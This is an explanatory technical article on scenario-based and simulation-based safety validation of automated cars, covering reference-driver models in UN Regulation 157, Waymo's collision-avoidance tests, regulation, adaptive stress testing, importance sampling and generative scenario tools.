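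Menzel and colleagues define three levels of detail for scenarios: functional, logical and concrete. Later work added a fourth, the abstract scenario, which *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) discusses alongside the others. The table applies all four to an invented case in which car B cuts in ahead of automated car A in dense motorway traffic.

| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
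|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the automated car |
| Abstract | Formal relations between the objects | B is in the lane next to A's, ahead of A and slower, and later B is in A's lane and still ahead |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | A's speed is 10 to 16 m/s, A closes on B at 2 to 8 m/s, the gap is 5 to 30 m, and B moves sideways at 0.5 to 2 m/s |
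| Concrete | One value for each parameter | 15 m/s, 5 m/s, 10 m and 1 m/s |

The gap here is the distance between the two cars when B's drift towards A's lane becomes noticeable.

Each level suits a different stage of development. Experts can discuss hazards in words, engineers need ranges to write technical requirements, and testers need exact values to make a test repeatable. Even exact values may leave some freedom, since two laboratories could use the same four numbers from the table and still steer B along different curves. *On Scenario Formalisms* distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories.

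A concrete scenario becomes a test case once it has pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains.

The simplest way to get concrete scenarios from a logical one is a grid. With steps of 1 m/s for A's speed and the closing speed, 5 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for B's sideways speed, the cut-in yields

7 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 1,176 tests.

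Halving the step size for every parameter gives 13 × 13 × 11 × 7 = 13,013 combinations. Testing each one on wet and dry roads, by day and by night, brings the total for a single functional scenario to 52,052. Engineers call this the parameter explosion. A common remedy is to group values that should lead to the same behaviour and test one or two from each group, along with values at the boundaries. How much of the ODD these tests cover has to be assessed separately.

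The usual measure of how critical a concrete scenario is, time to collision (TTC), divides the gap by the closing speed. In the concrete case above,

TTC = 10 m / 5 m/s = 2 seconds.

The calculation assumes that both cars keep their present speeds, so it measures some dangers poorly. If one car follows two metres behind another at exactly the same speed, the calculation predicts no collision, but the rear car has almost no chance of avoiding one if the front car brakes.

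### Six layers of a traffic scene

The four parameters leave out most of the scene, including the guardrail, the drizzle and the speed limit. PEGASUS extended an earlier four-layer scheme into a six-layer model of everything around the vehicle. Scholtes and colleagues revised the six-layer model for cities.

| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights | Three lanes with dashed markings |
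| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | A lane that roadworks have narrowed |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | A, B and their movements |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy roads | Drizzle at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Messages between vehicles, the state of traffic lights and switchable signs | An electronic sign showing 60 km/h |

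The layers let engineers change one part of a scene and keep the rest. For example, they can run the same cut-in with and without the roadworks, or test a planner without the roadside structures and weather that mainly affect perception. The model covers only what an observer could see or measure, so it excludes B's intentions.

Some objects move between layers. A standing tree belongs to layer 2, a falling tree to layer 4, and a tree lying across the road to layer 3. Without these distinctions, two teams could file the same scene under different headings and fail to notice that they had tested it twice.

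### Expert lists and recorded drives

Engineers can build the list of scenarios from expert knowledge. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers at Waymo combine terms from a vocabulary of road users, positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls. They then discard combinations that the ODD excludes and those that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that each turn right. This method can produce situations that nobody has recorded, but only those the vocabulary can describe, and it does not show how often each situation occurs.

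Recorded traffic provides data on how often scenarios occur. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) uses scenario types from a UN regulation to extract concrete scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how an analyst can assign a recorded cut-in to an existing logical scenario if all the cut-in's values fall within that scenario's ranges, and otherwise create a new logical scenario.

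Recordings also show which values occur together. The grid above includes a car that cuts in 5 metres ahead of another that is closing at 8 m/s, which leaves 0.6 seconds to avoid a collision. Few drivers would do that, yet the grid gives it the same weight as an ordinary lane change. A few hours of recorded traffic contain hardly any near-crashes, though, so recordings provide little data on the situations where testing matters most.

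Waymo combines the two methods and adds police crash records, dashcam footage and studies that film ordinary drivers. When it prepared to run cars without a driver in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers started with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Their test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, jumps from the back of a delivery lorry, or leaves a crossing on a scooter.

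Waymo also checked the list against 419 events from road tests in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user's surprising action. The list had no counterpart for 106 of these events, including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways the engineers had not thought of. Waymo had by then worked on the list for about six years. It added the missing scenarios, but the gaps suggest that even an experienced developer needs road driving to find what its list lacks.

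### The reference drivers of UN Regulation 157

No car can avoid every crash, so a test needs a standard for which ones it should avoid. One option is to expect it to avoid those a good human driver would. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. Where the original text sets no specific requirement, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the copy in the legal database Lexploria. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

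The regulation's first reference driver model defines this phrase numerically. The driver notices a cut-in when the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars wander that far without changing lane. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and moving to the brake takes another 0.75. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The model treats a TTC below 2 seconds as dangerous.

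In the concrete cut-in, A's closing speed is 5 m/s and the gap is 10 metres. With the reference driver in A,

- the gap shrinks by 5.75 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking begins,
- by another 2.5 metres while the braking builds up,
- and by a final 0.5 metres before A is as slow as B.

That uses 8.8 of the 10 metres. The reference driver avoids the crash, so an automated car that hits B fails the test.

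If A closes at 8 m/s and the gap is 15 metres, the TTC is 1.9 seconds. The reference driver needs 15.7 metres to avoid B, and so hits it at a relative speed of about 12 km/h. By this standard the crash is unpreventable, so an automated car can hit B without failing, but it still has to reduce the severity of the crash.

The original regulation also has a formula specifically for cut-ins. It applies once B's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line, if B keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the TTC at that moment exceeds

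v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At 5 m/s the threshold is 0.77 seconds. If B is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, B's tyre reaches that point when the TTC is about 1.2 seconds, so A must avoid the collision under this rule as well. The 0.35 seconds is shorter than the human delay partly because the clock starts later, when B is already in A's lane.

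After avoiding contact, A must also drop back, because the original regulation's table gives a following distance of about 23 metres at A's speed of 54 km/h.

The 2022 amendment added a second model of a reference driver, one who anticipates risk and brakes gently before an emergency develops. Neither model has been shown to match a careful human driver. When researchers applied both to 38 near-crashes from real traffic, the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers. One model braked so late that it crashed in three cases where the human had not, so an automated car could also have crashed in those cases and still matched that model.

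### Waymo's reference driver

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fixed reaction time as the main weakness of models of this kind. People react faster to a child who runs into the road than to a car that drifts over a line, and it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. Waymo's alternative is NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, although every real driver sometimes looks away.

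NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event develops. Kusano and colleagues call the time from the beginning to the end of this development the ramp-up time, and the model has the form

response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

If a is 0.4 seconds and b is 0.6, both invented values, the driver responds after 0.7 seconds to a pedestrian whose movement takes half a second to become clear, and after 1.6 seconds to a lane change that takes two seconds to become clear. Waymo estimates the relationship from recordings of real drivers and lowers a to make the test stricter. It uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

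After responding, the model brakes, swerves left or swerves right, and Waymo counts whichever has the best outcome. A human would have to choose without knowing the outcome, so counting the best one makes the benchmark harder to beat.

NIEON is lenient in that it starts each conflict at the speed and position of the Waymo car under test. If the car approaches a blind junction too fast, the reference driver does too, so the comparison does not count the speed against the car. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor, ReD, which models a driver who updates expectations as the situation develops, chooses between braking and steering, and can slow down before a conflict begins. The announcement includes no results comparing Waymo's cars with ReD.

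### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

The largest scenario programme with a published design is the one Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues describe more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, all of which begin when another road user does something surprising. A pedestrian or cyclist is involved in 48 per cent of them, and another vehicle in the rest.

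The scenarios fall into 35 groups, such as vehicles that cross the car's path at a junction. In each group, Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number that carry a substantial risk of serious injury. A risk counts as substantial if it is at least 10 per cent for most pedestrians and cyclists, 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, or 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians. The software must also meet this standard across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists, but the software can still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios.

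A scenario that NIEON always passes or always fails does little to show whether the driving system or NIEON is better. The engineers therefore vary NIEON's response time and check whether its failure rate in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If the rate in a group doesn't, they add scenarios to that group. They do not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot be converted into a crash rate.

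Waymo's software met the standard on both counts, although Kusano and colleagues do not give the number of collisions for either side. The tests exclude sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. They also don't count a crash in which a third vehicle hits the car after it has braked or swerved to avoid the original conflict, so braking very hard can look safer in these tests than it would be in dense traffic.

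### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Waymo's researchers have also simulated real fatal crashes with its software in place of a driver. For *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues selected fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 that fell within the ODD and had enough data. They used police files to reconstruct how the vehicles had moved in 72 crashes. The software replaced one driver at a time, which gave 91 simulations.

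| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responded to it | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The result for drivers who started the conflict is less impressive where they broke a traffic rule, because the simulation then mostly confirms that the software obeys such rules. In one example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the original driver sped through a red light. The simulated car kept to the speed limit and stopped, so the crash could not happen. In the crashes that simulation left unchanged, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

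The responder cases are more informative, and the software usually avoided the crash without braking hard. In the later study, Scanlon and colleagues ran NIEON in the 16 cases where the simulated car still faced an urgent conflict that it had some chance of avoiding. The Waymo software prevented 12 of the crashes and removed 93 per cent of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84 per cent. The study appeared at an SAE International conference in April 2026, but Waymo had released the same results in 2022, so they describe software from 2022 or earlier.

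A difference of two crashes in 16 is small. The better evidence is that NIEON did not do better than the software in any individual case. But the study cannot show that the software is safer overall, because every case is a crash that a human driver had. The sample therefore excludes crashes that only an automated car would have, for instance because it fails to recognise an unusual vehicle.

### Simulation, track and road

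Developers use simulation to run many scenarios, tracks to test real vehicles and sensors under controlled conditions, and road driving to find situations missing from their list of scenarios. In simulation, Waymo can test new software on thousands of scenarios within hours, which would take months or years on a track (Waymo, 2022).

Most of Waymo's scenarios begin on a track, where staff act out a conflict at a safe distance while a car records it. Engineers then change the speeds or positions in the recording to make the conflict urgent, and run the new software on it in simulation. They do the same with dangerous moments from road tests. When a conflict would be too fast to stage, or involves something the track lacks, such as a tram, they build the whole scene in simulation.

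Before each new driverless service, Waymo checks its simulation by repeating about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using the same software and soft dummies that the car can safely hit. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at any given moment, meaning that it slowed no sooner. Because the targets must be soft, the check is limited to dummies such as pedestrians and cyclists, and it provides little direct evidence of the simulation's accuracy for the half of the programme that involves other vehicles.

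Two international standards provide a common process for scenario-based testing. ISO 34502, from 2022, describes how to identify risk factors in an ODD and derive critical scenarios from them. According to Kusano and colleagues' summary, it lets developers set the safety goal as either a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or a reference driver whose performance the system must match. ISO 34505, from 2025, covers the next stage, in which engineers evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases with starting conditions and expected results. Neither standard lists tests that a car must pass. Developers who follow both still have to choose the parameter ranges, and two developers with the same ODD could choose differently.

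### Scenarios in law

Regulation 157 does contain a list. Its tests cover

- keeping the lane,
- following another vehicle,
- stopping for a road user or object in the lane,
- responding to a cut-in,
- responding to a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle,
- and detecting road users across the required field of view.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is a broader European Union law for vehicles that need no driver. It sets the conditions for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. Its annexes contain a minimum set of traffic scenarios and tests for the track and the road. These include the manoeuvres in Regulation 157, along with lane changes, turning and crossing at junctions, and parking where the ODD includes it. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show why the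 results are credible. An amendment that has applied since 24 March 2026 added detailed requirements and validation procedures for automated valet parking, as ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* reports.

On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automatic parking. Manufacturers must run simulation, closed-course and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, which had an annex matching each technical requirement to a type of test, according to the contents list in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024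 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). According to IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary that predates the standard's publication by four months, assessors also examine the manufacturer's safety case and run conformity tests.

The European and Chinese rules both combine prescribed tests with a review of the manufacturer's evidence, and the UN's general regulation of June 2026 extends this approach.

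### Tuning to the test

A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can tune a car specifically for them. If engineers adjust the braking until the car passes a cut-in at 10 metres, it may still do badly at 8 or 12. This can happen without deliberate cheating of the kind Volkswagen committed when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The incentive to tune for the tests grows when several organisations use the same few. Zenzic's *ALKS Technical Report* (2022), on a trial consumer rating in Britain, chose the cut-in and cut-out partly because they were already in Regulation 157 and the Euro NCAP programme, which would save manufacturers work.

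Regulators usually publish the type of scenario but not the exact values. Under Regulation 157, inspectors choose combinations of parameters, such as the car's speed and the target's position, including some where the system is not expected to avoid a collision. A manufacturer can then prepare for cut-ins in general, which is desirable, but not for the specific values tested.

How well this works depends on the number of tests. If a system fails 5 per cent of the 1,176 cut-ins in the grid and an inspector picks 20 at random, the system will pass all 20 about 36 per cent of the time. With 60 tests, this falls below 5 per cent, but 60 staged cut-ins are a lot for a test track, and a cut-in is only one scenario. Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a failure by choosing values near the limit of what the reference driver can avoid, and automated search can look for failures directly.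 However, varying the parameters does not test types of scenario that are missing from the list.

Developers face a similar problem with their own tests. Waymo keeps its scenarios fixed between software versions because changing them would make the versions hard to compare. But engineers who use the same scenarios to judge each change will gradually fit the software to them, even unintentionally. New scenarios from road tests partly counteract this.

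An improved release can also score lower on fixed tests. Kusano and colleagues describe a release whose score fell in one group of pedestrian scenarios. The earlier version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder but made contact in more of the simulations. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it because it still met the standard against NIEON.

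## Searching for failures and estimating rare ones in simulation

A list of scenarios contains only what people imagined or recorded, and even Waymo's had gaps that only road tests exposed. Many simulation specialists therefore prefer to have an algorithm search for failures. The algorithm controls things outside the driving system, such as a pedestrian's steps or the noise in a sensor, and keeps changing them until the simulated car fails. It can combine disturbances that few engineers would think to combine, such as a small error in a measured position just as a pedestrian speeds up. But it can vary only the quantities that people let it control, so if the simulator has no mattresses, the search cannot test how the car responds to one on the road.

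Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) divide this work into three tasks in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Let x be the full sequence of choices the algorithm makes during one simulated run, and p(x) the likelihood of that sequence in real traffic.

| Task | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Does any x make the car fail? | A failure |
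| Most-likely failure analysis | Which x with the highest p(x) makes the car fail? | The likeliest failure |
| Failure probability estimation | How often does the car fail if each x occurs as often as p(x) implies? | A rate |

Finding failures and estimating how often they occur are different tasks, though people often confuse them. If a search produces crashes in 500 of 1,000 runs, the car's crash rate is not 50 per cent, because the search steered the simulation towards crashes. Engineers can repair a fault after seeing it once, but deciding whether to release the car also requires an estimate of the failure rate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method for estimating the rate can also find failures and identify the most likely one, since it has to find them and work out how likely each one is.

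These methods usually treat the car as a black box, so the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without analysing the software. Formal verification could in principle prove that no failure exists, but it rarely works for systems this large. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) adds that such a proof would need a full definition of correct driving, which nobody can give. It gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry coming from behind. The paper instead measures the shortest time to collision in each run and estimates how often this falls below a safety threshold in ordinary traffic.

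### Falsification

Random trials take a long time to find a rare failure. Falsification is faster because it scores each run by how close the car came to failing, then uses the scores to choose the next run. Suppose the car must always stay at least half a metre from a pedestrian, and d(t) is the distance between them at time t. A suitable score is

c(x) = min d(t) − 0.5,

where the minimum is over the whole run. A negative score means that the car broke the rule. If the closest approach is 3 metres, the score is 2.5. If the pedestrian sets off half a second later and the closest approach falls to 1.2 metres, the score is 0.7, so the algorithm tries setting off later still.

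Engineers can write more complicated requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually be true. Software then calculates a similar margin for each run. Specialists call this margin "robustness", although it describes a single run, not how well the car copes with its operating conditions.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several ways to choose the next simulation run, including genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning. All of them can miss failures. For example, the score guiding the search may jump when a tiny change makes the car swerve instead of brake, and the algorithm may search in the wrong direction as a result. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the tester can show that it explored the possibilities well.

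### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can return failures that depend on unrealistic behavior, such as a pedestrian accelerating as fast as a sports car. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee et al., 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) adapted it to cars.

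The method treats a run as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. In Koren and colleagues' test, a simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 miles an hour while one or two pedestrians walk across.

- The state consists of each pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car.
- The disturbance action consists of six numbers per pedestrian at every time step: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed in each direction.
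- The reward is 0 when a collision occurs. If the run ends without one, the reward is −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian. At every other step it is −log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the action is.

The large penalty makes the algorithm search for a collision above all, and the distance term guides early attempts towards near misses. The penalty at each step favours collisions that need little departure from usual behaviour, in which pedestrians keep a steady course and the sensors make no errors.

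The search found collisions that happened because the car ignored any pedestrian who was not yet in the road. Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search did, and it needed fewer simulation steps. Koren and colleagues deliberately used a simple, unsafe driving program, so the result shows that the method works but not that it would find subtle faults in mature software.

The reward is also only a rough substitute for probability. In a hypothetical example, one collision requires ten actions with M = 1, and another requires one action with M = 5 and nine average ones (M = 0). The penalties are 6.9 and 1.8, so the second collision receives the higher reward. But under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume for pedestrians and sensors, likelihood falls as exp(−M²/2), which makes the first collision about 1,800 times as likely. Testers should therefore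 recalculate the likelihood of any failure the search returns.

### Unavoidable and repetitive failures

Even a likely collision is of little use to engineers if no driver could have prevented it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find such cases, for instance a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticizes falsification in general for often converging on a single failure and leaving others unexplored.

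To exclude unavoidable collisions, Corso, Du and colleagues counted only those in which the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for more than a set share of the run. They trained one search with this condition and one without it, and sampled 1,000 runs from each. The car was blameless in the most common type of collision found without the condition, whereas in most collisions found with it, the car had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the time. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, a fault that engineers can work on.

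This remedy depends on which behavior counts as improper under RSS. In these tests, the car's behavior counted as improper only once a collision was imminent, so a car that approached a row of parked vans too fast and then braked hard for a child could be judged to have behaved properly. Lee and colleagues describe another approach, a version of adaptive stress testing that compares two driving systems and looks for failures of one that the other avoids. Every failure found this way is therefore avoidable, but the method misses failures that both systems share.

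To keep the search from repeating similar collisions, Corso, Du and colleagues added a reward for collisions whose paths differ from those already found. Other researchers have discouraged implausible behaviour by penalising simulated drivers who break traffic laws. That penalty has to be set carefully, because real drivers do run red lights and a car has to cope with them. A likelihood model handles this better if it assigns the right probability to breaking the law.

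### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. If the true probability of failure per run is p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, which for small p is approximately

1/√(np).

The relative error therefore depends on the expected number of failures, np. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs. At 30 seconds each, those runs total about 95 years of simulated driving, or 35 days on 1,000 computers running in real time. A developer might manage this once, but not after every software change. A detailed simulation of cameras and lidar may also run slower than real time.

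### Counting common failures as rare ones

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous situations much more common in the simulation than in real traffic, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let q(x) be the probability of x in the altered traffic. The estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight.

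In an invented example, another driver cuts in dangerously in one run out of 10,000. The car crashes in 1 per cent of those runs and never otherwise, so the true crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes half of the runs contain a dangerous cut-in, which gives each of them a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimate is

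100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct. The relative error is about 10 per cent, as in plain simulation, but with 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works badly if the tester is wrong about what causes crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million runs without a cut-in, so the true probability is about two in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 1 per cent chance of including such a crash, so the tester will almost always estimate about one in a million, half the true figure. If such a crash does appear, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate about a hundredfold. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that the probabilities can be misleading when testers speed up the search for failures.

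Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the decisions in it. Suppose the weights of the altered decisions are independent, and each has an average of 1 and an average square of 1.1. The squared weight of the run then averages 1.6 after five altered decisions and almost 14,000 after 100, and a few runs with very large weights determine the estimate. Importance sampling therefore worked mainly for short scenes with few other road users, unless the tester altered only a small number of decisions.

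### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, distinguish two difficulties. The curse of dimensionality is that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, for example when a tester adds parameters to the cut-in grid. The curse of rarity is that almost all the data contain no information about the events that matter, so collecting more data helps slowly.

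They show how this rarity affects the training of a neural network. In each round of training, software estimates which changes to the network would improve its performance. Suppose that only a share ρ of the data contributes to this estimate on average and the rest adds only noise. Under an independence assumption, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from the informative data alone. If one moment in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large.

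To discard the uninformative data, the tester first has to identify it. Keeping only crashes isn't enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses. Most of the drive before a crash may also be uninformative. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) address this problem by training a model in stages to predict the probability of a dangerous event in the next time step. They concentrate the data further on rare events at each stage. Earlier methods tended either to raise too many false alarms or to miss dangerous moments.

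Liu and Feng considered automated cars much less safe than human drivers, and they also used rarity to explain why. Waymo's later injury record contradicts that view as a general claim, but the statistical argument does not depend on it.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines importance sampling with discarding uninformative data. In the simulated traffic, other cars nearly always behave like the human drivers in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, and the software records the corresponding importance weight. Because the network alters few decisions, the weights stay manageable even on long drives.

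The network learns from a reward that is zero unless the tested car crashes. A crash brings a penalty, which is largest for crashes with a high weight, meaning those that are still too rare in the altered traffic compared with ordinary traffic. Training therefore makes the estimate more precise instead of producing as many crashes as possible.

Dense reinforcement learning removes from the training data the moments in which no crash is likely to follow within about a second. Feng and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest to the tested one and tried to cause crashes. They removed 99.3 per cent of all time steps and 80.5 per cent of runs entirely. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, made no progress, but the dense version learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars boxed in the tested car.

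They then checked the estimates against plain simulation on a two-lane motorway. About 234 million plain runs of 400 metres each produced roughly 37 crashes, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. In 3.15 million runs with altered traffic, the unweighted crash rate was about 20,000 times as high. After weighting, the two methods' estimates agreed within their margins of error.

| Test | Plain simulation | Altered traffic | Reduction |
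|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. The last two rows come from tests of a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a traffic simulator, which kept their movements synchronised with those of the real car.

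The reductions are impressive, but a margin of 30 per cent is wide, and the figures exclude the simulation needed to train the network. The track tests also could not show how well the car's sensors detect real vehicles, because no real vehicles were around it. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and other vehicles, which belong to two of the six layers of a traffic scene, and left weather for later work.

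The network may also learn to avoid some kinds of crash. The weighted estimate is correct on average only if every crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the altered traffic. Feng and colleagues found that the estimate was too low when the network trained on data from its own altered traffic. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

### Errors in the traffic model

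The estimates that Feng and colleagues call "unbiased" are unbiased relative to the simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash probability in the earlier example is two in a million. The tester still gets one in a million, and more runs make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Liu and Feng acknowledge that errors in modelling behaviour limit what simulation can show. They note that even a small absolute error matters when the dangerous behaviour has a probability of about one in a million.

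Weighting does make it easy to check how much such an error matters. The tester can replace the 0.0001 in the example with 0.0002, which doubles the weights and the estimate without any new runs. Repeating this for a range of plausible values shows how much the estimated crash rate depends on each assumption. This helps only with behaviour that the simulation already includes, so it can't correct for a manoeuvre that the simulated drivers never make, or for drivers who react differently to an automated car. More recorded driving reduces these errors, but events this rare hardly appear even in large datasets.

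### A small representative test set

Testers can also take test cases directly from recorded drives, so that they depend less on a traffic model. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose Kernel Test Case Sampling in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. The method selects a small set of cases that should resemble real driving as a whole and include rare, high-risk situations.

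Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes a test based on a US study that recorded ordinary drivers over 33 million miles. The researchers drew about 300,000 segments from the recordings, covering some 31,000 miles, and weighted dangerous events differently from everyday driving. They selected test cases from these segments and compared driving systems with average human performance. Feng Guo, who helped lead the work, argues that this is fairer than comparing crash records, because companies choose relatively safe places for their first services.

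In a hypothetical example, 1 per cent of driving segments are dangerous, and a tester selects 100 dangerous and 100 ordinary ones. The car fails in five of the dangerous segments and none of the ordinary ones. The weighted failure rate is 0.01 × 5 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. However, no failures in 100 ordinary segments is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent in ordinary driving, which would raise the overall rate to about 3 per cent. A small set is much better for comparing responses to difficult situations than for establishing that failures are rare. Graded measures, such as how hard the car brakes, make a small set more useful because every segment then provides information.

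### Generated scenarios and world models

Tests built on recordings, such as most of Waymo's scenario tests and those in Nvidia's AlpaSim, can only vary those recordings. Generative simulators can produce new traffic or entirely new scenes. Some use a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop. In closed-loop versions, the prediction accounts for the tested car's actions.

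Generative systems differ in what they produce. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes GAIA-1, which generates realistic video from text or sensor data, and TrafficGen, which generates the behaviour of road users. UMGen generates maps, traffic and the car's own motion together, while Genesis generates matching camera video and lidar data. A perception test needs realistic sensor data, but a planner test may need only positions and speeds.

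Language models can also write scenarios as code for an existing simulator. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes using one to turn descriptions of hazards into programs for the CARLA simulator. Of 200 programs, 94.2 per cent had correct syntax, and 91.5 per cent matched the description. The remaining 8.5 per cent could mislead a tester who trusted the description without checking the simulation.

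The realism of generated scenes is harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues found no standard measures of scenario quality, and all the earlier surveys they reviewed identified validation as a major challenge. Video can look convincing even if a car in it turns more sharply than its tyres would allow. A collision may also result from an error in the generator, such as when a vehicle suddenly appears in front of the tested car.

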